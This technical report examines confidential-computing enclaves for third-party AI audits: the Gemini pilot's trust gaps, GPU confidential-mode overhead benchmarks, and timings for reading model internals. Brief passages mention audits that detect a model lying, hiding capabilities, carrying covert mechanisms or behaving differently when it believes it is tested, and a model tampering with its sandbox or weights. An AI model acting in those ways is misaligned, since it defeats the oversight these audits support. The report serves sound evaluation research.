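AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons working groups that included AVERI had defined these hazards and the criteria for a violation. Data providers supplied the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the working groups.

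If the enclave worked as intended, MLCommons can use the same prompts on the next model. Had AVERI sent them through Google's API, MLCommons could no longer have been sure that the prompts were new to later Gemini models.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses, and had its own staff judge them. OpenMined writes that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The responses needed protection too, since a detailed response usually reveals the prompt.

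This arrangement was simpler than the full design. In the general description of the framework, the evaluator receives only aggregate metrics, but in the pilot AVERI received the answers themselves. Google gave up very little by sharing them, because any API customer can collect answers from the model. AVERI's staff could then do the scoring, so there is no mention in the account of the test of secret scoring code for Google to approve. AVERI did not ask for activations or other internal signals. The pilot was therefore a black-box test with private prompts, and it did not address the harder problem of white-box results.

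The evaluation by Singapore's institute is harder to assess because Trask and colleagues describe the subject of its prompts but not how many there were, who judged the answers or what criteria they used.

### What nobody measured

For both Gemini evaluations, the technical report leaves out the number of prompts, the scores, the running time and the cost. The benchmark version is also unclear. The introduction gives it as 1.0 of AI Risk and Reliability (AIRR), named after the MLCommons programme behind AILuminate, but the description of the experiment gives it as AIRR 1.4. The partners may have had good reasons to keep the scores private, but the reason for leaving out the running time is less obvious.

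Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 article on NVIDIA's technical blog for the technical report's only performance figure, "less than 5% compute overhead" for their framework. The article predates the pilot by three years, so the figure cannot be a measurement of the pilot. The report on the 2024 rehearsal also relies on a citation for its figure of less than 5% overhead for GPU enclaves. The partners could have measured the overhead themselves by running the same prompts through the same model with confidential mode on and then off. This would have been easy for Google, which owned both the model and the machine.

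The partners reported no attempt to break into the system. Their claim that Google could not see the prompts is inferred from the system's design, and they did not test it. Google was unusually well placed to run such a test because its engineers run the host. A team with administrator access could have tried to recover dummy prompts from a running enclave.

A simpler check could have detected accidental leaks. AVERI could have included a few worthless prompts containing unique nonsense strings, and Google could have searched its logs for those strings afterwards. A match would have revealed the kind of mistake that worries auditors, though the absence of matches would not prove that the enclave was secure.

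In the 2026 report, Trask and colleagues also write that the main bottleneck is no longer hardware overhead but human coordination, particularly legal agreements and code review. This is plausible, since OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the pilot. But the evidence they cite is the 2024 rehearsal, and they don't report how long coordination took in 2026. The only timing of human coordination in either pilot therefore comes from one call about public material.

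### Google as developer, host and verifier

The two rounds divided up the roles quite differently:

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 Gemini pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google |
| Auditor | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | MLCommons' reserve prompts and Singapore's own set (both private) |
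| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Timings published in the pilot's report | 28 min 3 s, including 1 min 11 s of machine time | None |

The case for enclaves depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not colluding. In the Gemini pilot, Google operated the cloud and also had a possible interest in AVERI's prompts. AVERI's protection therefore depended on Intel and NVIDIA not helping Google, and on Google not exploiting a flaw in their products.

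That would still be substantial protection if Google had needed the chip makers' help, but given the limits that Trask and colleagues acknowledge, Google might not have needed it.

The attestation is the most serious of these. The design calls for an independent check of the report, but AVERI could not make one because Google's services both signed and verified it. AVERI was therefore relying on Google's word about what was running on Google's machine. A dishonest Google could have run the software on an unprotected server and signed a false report without Intel's involvement. The software in the enclave included NVIDIA's tools for checking the GPU, but a false report could also have hidden changes to those tools, and the authors do not mention AVERI obtaining evidence about the GPU in any other way.

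Even with a perfect attestation, AVERI would have had to trust the part of Google's inference code that it could not inspect. The local socket suggests that the model server did not need a network connection, but Trask and colleagues describe nothing that would have stopped it from using one.

The guest operating system, which runs inside the enclave, is a smaller concern. Google publishes its source code and expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process. But every build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file and compare the hashes. To insert altered code, Google would also have had to get around the outside validation.

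The assumption about collusion therefore mattered much less than it appears to. It would have made a difference if Google had followed the rules on attestation and on its own code, but had then tried to read the enclave's memory from outside. Google would not have needed to collude with anyone if it had been willing to break those rules.

Fifteen of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Andrew Trask, the first author, lists both Google and OpenMined, whose software was supposed to act as the intermediary between the two sides. OpenMined also names Google among PySyft's early funders. PySyft is open source, so an auditor can inspect it regardless of these connections. Still, the joint account of the pilot comes entirely from organisations that took part in it, which makes the missing measurements more regrettable.

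The pilot required much less of Google. The weights stayed in Google's own cloud, on hardware it controlled, and an ordinary API would have kept them from AVERI just as well. The enclave added protection for the prompts. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer would send its weights to an enclave on somebody else's machines. The 2024 rehearsal had a separate host but no secret weights, so neither round combined secret weights with a host independent of the developer.

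### Why accept these terms?

Trask and colleagues do not say why AVERI accepted the uninspected code. The most likely reason is that the realistic alternative was worse, because with Google's API, AVERI would have had only Google's promise not to keep its prompts.

The setup also looks much better if the main danger is an accident, and Trask and colleagues emphasise "inadvertent" leaks. In the pilot, the prompts never passed through Google's ordinary servers in readable form, as they would have with a zero-logging API, so a careless engineer elsewhere in Google could not have added them to a training set. Someone could have stolen them only by forging an attestation report or planting code that sent them out, and discovery would have badly damaged Google's reputation.

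The pilot probably protected against ordinary benchmark contamination better than a contract would have. The main reservation is the uninspected code, which could have contained a forgotten function that reports usage data. Such a leak would also be accidental, and nobody at AVERI could rule it out.

The argument is weaker for auditors who have to consider deliberate spying. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind evaluations to be particularly important for highly sensitive tests, such as those in cybersecurity or by government bodies. For example, a security agency that wanted to test a model on undisclosed software flaws could not sensibly accept a setup in which the developer vouches for its own machine. Google DeepMind's and OpenMined's announcements both omit the uninspected code and Google's part in the attestation, so anyone considering such a test would need to read the technical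 report.

Some of the remedies look easier than others. Having the auditor, or a third party it trusts, check Intel's signature directly would close the largest gap without any change to Gemini. Restricting the inference code to an allow-list would mean rewriting part of it, which Google judged too much work. Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would remove Google's physical access to the prompts, but it would give that company physical access to the machine holding Google's weights. Google might well refuse, and the evidence about physical attacks would give it good reason to. Trask and colleagues say future work will return to the security improvements and the problem with the inference code.

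### Larger models and other auditors

A single H100 was enough for Flash-Lite, but Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. Testing one of those in an enclave would require many GPUs across several machines, with encrypted links between them, which they plan to attempt next. They also want to add deferred execution, in which the auditor specifies the operations and the enclave runs them later without showing the auditor how the model is built. This would address the exposure of the model's architecture in the 2024 rehearsal.

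Clusters bring back a problem that the single-GPU pilots avoided. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of encrypted messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model to whoever runs the network. This leak would hardly matter to a developer that hosts its own tests, but it would give a developer another reason not to use a neutral host. Trask and colleagues also asked how the parties would schedule large jobs, follow their progress and divide the bill.

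The 2026 report ends with the more speculative idea that enclaves could help test highly advanced models on skills such as hacking. Trask and colleagues suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or the software running the test, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. The system they describe does not support this claim, because it measures software only as it loads. Halting the machine this way would require something that keeps measuring the software during the test and that the model cannot tamper with.

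The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, five months before the Gemini announcement. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. CAISI wants the research to inform voluntary standards, including ones for measuring how much AI systems raise workers' productivity. NIST's announcement does not name a model, a developer or a date for a first test.

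## Benchmarks of speed and cost for ordinary model queries

The reports on both pilots cite an overhead of less than 5% for running a model in confidential mode, but neither team measured it. Published benchmarks range from no slowdown to a delay between words more than twice as long. Much of that spread comes from differences in the software that serves the model, and some from how researchers calculate the percentage.

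### One slowdown, several percentages

Overhead is the extra time a task takes in confidential mode, divided by the time it takes without:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{t_{\text{conf}} - t_{\text{plain}}}{t_{\text{plain}}}$$

Most benchmarks instead report throughput, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a machine produces per second across all its requests. If throughput falls by a fraction $L$, each token takes $1/(1-L)$ times as much machine time, so the overhead is $L/(1-L)$. For example, a 50% loss of throughput is a 100% overhead.

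*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on one NVIDIA B200 GPU handling 64 requests at a time. Confidential mode cut throughput by 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The average delay between tokens rose by 51%, and the wait for the first token rose by 58%. The lower throughput raises the cost per token by 64% if both machines rent at the same hourly price, and by more if the confidential machine's rent is higher.

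An auditor usually submits all the prompts together and waits for the whole batch, so throughput matters more than the delays that someone chatting with a model would notice.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that confidential computing reduced throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B, a drop of 15.0%, and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a drop of 17.5%. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential throughput. Its percentages are correct as the extra machine time per token.

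### What a fair comparison holds constant

A fair test changes only the confidential setting and keeps the model files, machine, software, prompts and number of simultaneous requests the same. Asad and Grunseid did this on a single server, switching the GPU's confidential mode and Intel TDX on and off together. They also restarted the machine between runs, because an earlier test could leave the GPU in a bad state. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%. Even with restarts, single runs varied by about two percentage points, and a few were slightly faster in confidential mode, presumably by chance.

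*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found a 4–8% loss in a less controlled GPU test. The test compared a confidential and an ordinary type of machine rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so part of the loss may come from differences between the machines.

In their tests on processors without a GPU, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5–10.7% compared with a machine with no virtualisation, but by only 3.0–7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The second comparison is more relevant to cloud customers, who normally get a virtual machine with or without TDX.

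A slow baseline can also make the slowdown from confidential mode look smaller. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for private AI queries and reports a median throughput loss of 3.8%. Its baseline sends requests through the same kind of gateway as the confidential version. In the largest test, this gateway alone cut the speed of each request from 63 to 26 tokens per second. Because the gateway already makes requests take longer, any delay from the hardware protection is a smaller percentage of the total time. The comparison is reasonable for a service that needs a gateway anyway, but it probably understates how much the hardware protection itself slows queries.

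### Where the extra time goes

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed in confidential mode. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) conclude from tests on NVIDIA's H200 and newer B300 GPUs that the slowdown occurs when data or commands cross an encrypted link.

A model processes the whole prompt at once, then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the CPU may send the GPU hundreds or thousands of commands, each of which launches a small part of the calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, where it has to go through an encrypted channel. They propose estimating the extra time per step by multiplying the number of launches by about 12 microseconds.

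The rule of about 12 microseconds per launch fits one test with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. With eight requests at a time, each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The 2.28-millisecond difference corresponds to about 185 launches, which is roughly how many vLLM makes per step. The rule underestimates the extra time on a stripped-down test program with 181 launches per step, where it was about 20 microseconds per launch. The researchers describe 12 microseconds as a minimum.

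Recording the sequence of launches in advance, as a CUDA graph, lets the processor start all of them with one command. In the test program, this reduced the overhead from 140% to under 4%. Serving programs such as vLLM already use CUDA graphs, but they often split each step into many graphs, so many launches remain.

Confidential mode also slows queries by making the GPU wait. After each step, the GPU sends the new token back to the processor. Good serving software normally handles this transfer in the background while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU cannot write directly into the enclave's memory, so the encrypted token goes through a shared staging area. The serving program stops until the copy finishes, which leaves the GPU idle. In the Qwen3-8B test, the GPU was busy 57% of the time in confidential mode, compared with 74% normally.

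Programmers can fix this by having a separate worker do the copying while the main program continues. In one single-GPU test, this change cut the delay between tokens from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. It isn't clear how much of the slowdown in ordinary vLLM comes from waiting and how much from launches, because Asad and Grunseid attribute the same 50% slowdown to launches in one passage and to the missing copy fix in another.

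Confidential mode slows large models in a third way, because they run on several GPUs that exchange partial results many times per token. On B200s, encrypting the links between GPUs reduced their bandwidth by 10–18%, and the delay for a short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Verma and Drean found a similar added delay on H200s, which do not encrypt these links, so encryption is unlikely to be the main cause. They suspect bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Confidential mode on the newer GPUs also disables a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their partial results, so the GPUs must do this themselves.

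Software cannot remove this overhead entirely, but using fewer GPUs reduces it. When Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight B200 GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

Finally, confidential computing adds delays at start-up. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) and 2.0–3.3 seconds in *OpenPcc*, which then reuses the result for several minutes. Loading the weights also takes longer. Verma and Drean found that the fastest route from the processor to the GPU slowed from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. At those speeds, filling an 80 GB GPU would take 7–20 seconds instead of less than two. These delays would add little to the total time of an audit with thousands of prompts.

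### Why the benchmarks disagree

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises that confidential mode delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance. It tests a model with 397 billion parameters on B300s. The table below compares its results with the independent and commercial benchmarks. "Stock" software is the ordinary release, and "patched" software includes fixes for confidential mode. Where a source gives only one of the two percentages, the other is calculated with the formula above.

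| Benchmark | GPUs | Model and serving software | Throughput lost | Extra machine time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% | 4.6–8.1% |
| *OpenPcc* | 1 H100 | Llama 3 8B, vLLM | 3.8% (median) | 3.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 21.1% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | 26–39% | 35–63% |
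| Verma and Drean | 1 B300 | Gemma 4 31B, stock vLLM | 11–22% | 12–28% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, stock vLLM | 30–48% | 43–92% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock SGLang | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) | 1.2%, 7.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 1.5% or about 3% | 1.5% or about 3% |
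| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% | 1.0–8.1% |

Schambach and colleagues report an "overhead" of 35–63% in throughput and 35–74% in the delay between tokens, but don't clearly define the throughput figure. The two ranges are consistent only if that figure describes extra time, so their row in the table treats it as extra time.

Software explains the largest differences. Verma and Drean tested Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with three serving programs. Confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by only about 1% with the best of the versions that NVIDIA had adapted for it. One of the adapted programs was NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM, which Verma and Drean ran in version 1.3. Schambach and colleagues used the older version 0.17. Some settings that normally speed up a model also increase the overhead of confidential mode. Speculative decoding, in which the software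 guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, raised the overhead on a single GPU from about 21–26% to 70% because it needs more communication between the processor and the GPU.

For their best single-GPU result, Asad and Grunseid say that patches reduce a loss of 35–39% to under 1%, but they measured the high loss with an 8-billion-parameter model and the low one with a 72-billion-parameter model. A larger model does more arithmetic per step, so the fixed overhead would have been a smaller share of its time even without the patches. The recovery in the delay between tokens is better evidence that the patches work.

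Verma and Drean found that overhead fell with model size on one H200, from 8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 1% for one with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, since Qwen3-30B-A3B slowed down more than the smaller Mistral-7B. This is probably because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

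The loss also depends on the length of the answers. In one set of tests with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Processing a prompt on several GPUs sends a lot of data over the encrypted links, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. An auditor running a multiple-choice test, where each answer may be a single letter, could therefore see a larger loss than these averages.

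Handling many requests at once usually reduces the slowdown from confidential mode, because the GPU does more work per launch. With stock vLLM on eight B300s, confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by 118% for a single request and by 49% for 32 longer simultaneous requests. With patched software, the slowdown can instead grow with the number of requests, because most of the launch overhead is gone and more requests mean more encrypted traffic between the GPUs. The performance loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from roughly zero with up to eight requests to about 5% with 64.

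Wang and colleagues used the same kind of machine as the Gemini pilot and found overheads of 18% and 21%, about four times the figure that the pilot's report cites. Google's serving software may well have had lower overhead.

Wang and colleagues' figures for delay are less useful. They sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, but their other test suggests that the machine could complete only about 1.5. The average wait for the first token was 280 seconds without confidential mode and 341 seconds with it, and nearly all of that must have been queueing time. The throughput figures are still useful because an audit would also keep the machine fully busy. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity, which seems sensible for a similar machine with untuned software.

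NVIDIA's table shows a larger loss than its headline suggests. Throughput fell by an average of 3.9% across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests, and only two of the 14 reached 98% of normal performance. The ordinary runs also had an optional SGLang memory feature switched off. If that feature would have made them faster, the table understates the loss. Still, the results are close to those of Asad and Grunseid for patched software. They show what a customer can achieve with a large model and careful tuning, but a standard installation may perform much worse.

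Several authors have a commercial interest. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells AI queries run inside enclaves. *ENCLAVEX* has two authors from Scontain, whose software the system uses. Intel supported the work of Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich and lent them hardware. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, which is part of Mozilla.

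These interests can bias the numbers upward as well as downward. Tinfoil, for example, published some of the highest overheads, but it is also working on a faster version of vLLM and benefits if readers conclude that tuning takes expertise. The more practical problem is that most of Tinfoil's figures come from a single run per setting.

Any of these overheads would be acceptable for most audits. Suppose an auditor needs 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from Mistral-7B. At the speeds Wang and colleagues found, the job would take 1 hour 54 minutes on the ordinary machine and 2 hours 14 minutes in confidential mode, a difference of 20 minutes. Participants in the 2024 rehearsal spent longer than that agreeing on a five-question test. Audits that read a model's internals take longer, because their tools often cannot use CUDA graphs.

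### The cost of an enclave without a GPU

The Attestable Audits prototype by Schnabl and colleagues looks far more expensive because it ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. They compared four ways of running Llama 3.1 8B:

| Set-up | Price per hour (US dollars) | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 cores | 0.38 | 1.84 | 5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 0.19 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
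| 8 cores, no enclave | 0.38 | 3.54 | 3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU, no enclave | 0.89 | 202 | 0.12 |

The enclave ran on four cores and was only 10% slower than four cores without an enclave. It cost 2.2 times as much per token because it could use only half of a machine's cores, so the auditor had to rent an eight-core machine instead of a four-core one. The same eight-core machine produced tokens for about half the price when it used all its cores and ran no enclave.

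The enclave cost 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's abstract gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio between four cores without an enclave (2.61 dollars) and the GPU (0.12 dollars). The 48-fold difference is not due to hardware alone, because the GPU ran the full 16-bit model and the processors ran a version compressed to 4 bits.

The slow speed would be a bigger obstacle than the price. Generating ten million tokens in this enclave would cost $580, which many auditors could afford, but it would take about nine weeks. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to have an overhead "as small as" five times. The newer benchmarks are much more encouraging, since machine time less than doubles even in the worst throughput result in the comparison above.

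Processors can be cheaper than GPUs for small workloads. Chrapek and colleagues used recent Intel chips with built-in circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI models need, and software written to use those circuits. When Llama 2 7B handled only a few requests at a time, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor enclave, because most of the expensive GPU's capacity went unused. The processor's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests or with longer prompts. It also depended on fitting the model into the memory attached to one processor chip. Across two chips, the throughput loss with TDX rose to 12–24%, and the overhead with the older SGX design reached 230%. A processor enclave could therefore suit a small audit of a small model, but a GPU is better for a large batch of prompts.

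### Confidential mode across several GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that confidential computing did not support using several GPUs at once. Ansari repeated the claim in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* in April 2026, citing a 2025 paper by Petrie and colleagues. If the claim were true, enclaves could not hold most frontier models, which are too large for one GPU.

The claim is out of date. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode puts eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches that connect them into one confidential virtual machine. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed this mode in August 2025, when the B200 still supported only single-GPU use. A customer later reported working systems with eight B200s in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both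 single-GPU and multi-GPU use. Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model on eight B200s.

The older GPUs are less secure in this mode because they leave the links between GPUs unencrypted. A reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data on those links, but says equipment for reading NVIDIA's proprietary signals may be hard to obtain. A developer sending its weights to another company's data centre would have good reason to insist on B200s or later.

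Spreading a model over several machines is still difficult because, on the systems tested, confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with network cards. The data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends instead. For H100s, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid describe the same restriction on B200s but did not measure the slowdown. They expect direct transfers to become possible once hardware and software support a new standard for connecting devices securely to an enclave.

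### What cryptography would cost instead

Cryptographic methods could protect an audit without relying on an enclave, but they remain far too slow for large models. Homomorphic encryption can take up to 10,000 times as long as ordinary computation, according to Chrapek and colleagues. *OpenPcc* cites a 2025 system called THOR that runs at about 0.2 tokens per second on a GPU. At that rate, the ten million tokens in the example above would take about a year and a half. *OpenPcc* does not say how large THOR's model was, so a frontier model could be much slower.

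In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a scrambled share of the secret data and calculate the answer together without any of them seeing the whole. A 2026 system called SPRINT combines this with random noise, but the developer has to fine-tune the model before SPRINT can run it. This is a serious drawback for an audit because the auditor would be testing an altered model instead of the one customers use. *OpenPcc* gives no speed for SPRINT but describes the overhead of both cryptographic systems as too high for commercial use.

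A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own approach but give no timing. The proof could replace attestation, but it would not keep the auditor's questions secret, because the developer would normally run the model itself and see every prompt.

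## Timings for audits that read a model's internals

The benchmarks so far measure the speed of a model that takes in prompts and returns text. An auditor who wants to read the model's internals has to interrupt it as it runs. In a 2026 test of this kind of audit, confidential mode added 33–38% to the running time. That figure excludes most of the total slowdown, which came from the way the auditor's tool runs the model and would have occurred even without an enclave.

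### What the auditor does inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, a list of several thousand numbers represents the token, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, has proposed an audit system that offers four operations on a model's internals, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*:

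- Activation capture copies the numbers at chosen layers. The auditor can feed them to a probe, a small classifier that computes something like $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples. A probe might estimate whether the model is lying.
- Representation steering changes the numbers while the model runs, by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. The vector $v$ stands for some concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An auditor could push the model away from "this is a test" and see whether it behaves worse.
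- Expert-routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. GLM-5, for example, uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for any one token, according to the cloud company Vultr. The auditor records which experts the model picks, and might look for some that switch on only for dangerous topics.
- Input gradients measure how much a chosen output $y$ would change if each input number $x_i$ changed slightly, or $\partial y / \partial x_i$. They help to show which words in a prompt drove the answer. Computing them requires a backward pass, in which the GPU works back through every layer from the output to the input.

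Someone with the weights can read a model's internals on their own machine with ordinary research tools. Those tools can't reach a model inside an enclave from outside, because confidential mode turns off the GPU's debugging features and a well-built enclave has no remote login. The software that both parties approve therefore has to include any tools the auditor will use to read the internals.

### An interface in place of the weights

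*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which lets the auditor request analytical signals from the model without ever receiving the raw parameters. A "governed egress pipeline" then limits how much a series of requests could extract. The paper calls the result "de facto glass-box" access, which is close to the "de facto white-box" access that Tlaie and Farrell described a year earlier.

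The design is for questions that auditors cannot reliably answer from a model's outputs, such as whether the model is suppressing an ability, contains a covert mechanism, or still has hazardous knowledge that its developer tried to remove.

The paper calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready", but describes the instrumentation layer as a design that someone still has to build and validate. It recommends a pilot facility with limited scope. "Production-ready" seems a fair description of the hardware for models that fit on one server, but is harder to accept for larger models, since Trask and colleagues still list confidential clusters of many machines as future work.

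The paper also describes three deployment topologies, or ways of siting and running the facility. Each distributes trust differently, so that as many developers as possible will agree to take part. As in the Gemini pilot, the developer would presumably prefer its own data centre, and the auditor a neutral host.

An audit's speed also depends on where it runs. A developer sending its weights to an outside site may insist on the newer Blackwell GPUs, which encrypt the links between them, but confidential mode delays commands more on these GPUs than on older ones. Verma and Drean found that issuing one operation to a B300 took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in confidential mode, or 3.5 times as long, compared with about 2.0 times as long on the older generation. Audits that read internals issue far more separate operations than ordinary queries do, so an audit at an outside site could have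 a larger overhead than in the 2026 test.

### The test with GLM-5.1

Alejandro Tlaie of Pour Demain ran the test on Tinfoil's enclave platform, which ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who published the timings, work for Tinfoil and have an interest in showing that such audits are practical, though they openly say that the overhead was higher than usual. Because anyone can download GLM-5.1, the test shows that the method works on a very large model but doesn't show that a developer would submit a secret one.

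To read the internals, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute (the institute in the 2024 rehearsal, since renamed). Cooney's documentation for *vLLM-lens* explains how it works. The auditor's request names the layers to read, or supplies a steering vector and the layers to apply it to. The library attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that run whenever the model reaches those layers. Because vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, each hook must identify which numbers belong to which request. It copies the numbers for the auditor's request to the processor's memory and compresses them, and the library returns them with the answer.

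The hooks don't work with CUDA graphs, which reduce the overhead of ordinary queries by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it. Replaying repeats only the GPU operations and skips any Python code between them, so the hooks would never run. The library therefore turns recording off, and the CPU has to issue each of the hundreds of operations behind every token separately. This is slow on any machine and slower in confidential mode.

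McCann-Sayles and Verma give timings for three set-ups, each with confidential mode off and on. The extra seconds in the table are simple subtraction.

| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Extra seconds | Overhead | Overhead for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM with recordings | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary vLLM without recordings | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 | 33.1% | not given |
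| vllm-lens (without recordings) | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The timings in seconds are almost certainly for a model that the article doesn't name, not for GLM-5.1. The original table gives only percentages for GLM-5.1, in brackets, and these don't match the seconds beside them. According to the article, Pour Demain measured 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but the top of that range seems to come from the unnamed model. The figure for GLM-5.1 is 33.4%.

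### Where the 4.9-fold slowdown comes from

From the fastest set-up to the slowest, the unnamed model's time rose from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, or about 4.9 times. This splits into three factors:

$$\frac{2.168}{0.445} = \underbrace{\frac{1.589}{0.445}}_{3.57} \times \underbrace{\frac{1.567}{1.589}}_{0.99} \times \underbrace{\frac{2.168}{1.567}}_{1.38} \approx 4.87$$

Without encryption, turning off the recordings made the model 3.57 times slower. Adding the vllm-lens library made almost no difference, and the slight speed-up is presumably noise. Confidential mode then multiplied the time by 1.38. If these ratios held for longer jobs, a job that took an hour on ordinary software would take about 3.5 hours with vllm-lens and 4.9 hours with confidential mode as well.

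Slides on a similar library, *vLLM Hook*, also suggest that hooks add little running time. A small Microsoft model took about 2.7 seconds on vLLM with or without steering, compared with 25 seconds for steering on a slower library.

The percentages understate the combined effect of confidential mode and the missing recordings. Without recordings, the time that confidential mode added rose more than tenfold, from 0.049 to 0.525 seconds. The percentage overhead only tripled, from 11% to 33%, because the ordinary run also became much slower.

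Verma and Drean saw a similar effect in their own tests, where turning off the recordings added 25–35 percentage points to the overhead. The rise for GLM-5.1 was about 27 points, but that includes the library's effect because there is no timing for GLM-5.1 without it. Both sets of results come from Tinfoil, so an outside replication would be useful.

### A busy machine should do better

The factor of 4.9 probably overstates the overhead in a real audit. The run took half a second, so it probably produced a short answer to one or a few requests, and this kind of overhead usually shrinks when the machine handles many requests at once.

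The library's announcement, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), supports this. In a test without confidential mode, a model with 30 billion parameters answered 1,000 prompts on one GPU while the library captured one layer for every token. The model ran only about 20% slower than with ordinary vLLM. All the software ran at default settings, and vLLM normally uses recordings by default, so the 20% should include the loss from turning them off. In the Tinfoil table, turning off recordings made the model 3.5 times slower.

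McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report results for this batch test with confidential mode on and off, the comparison an auditor would most like to see.

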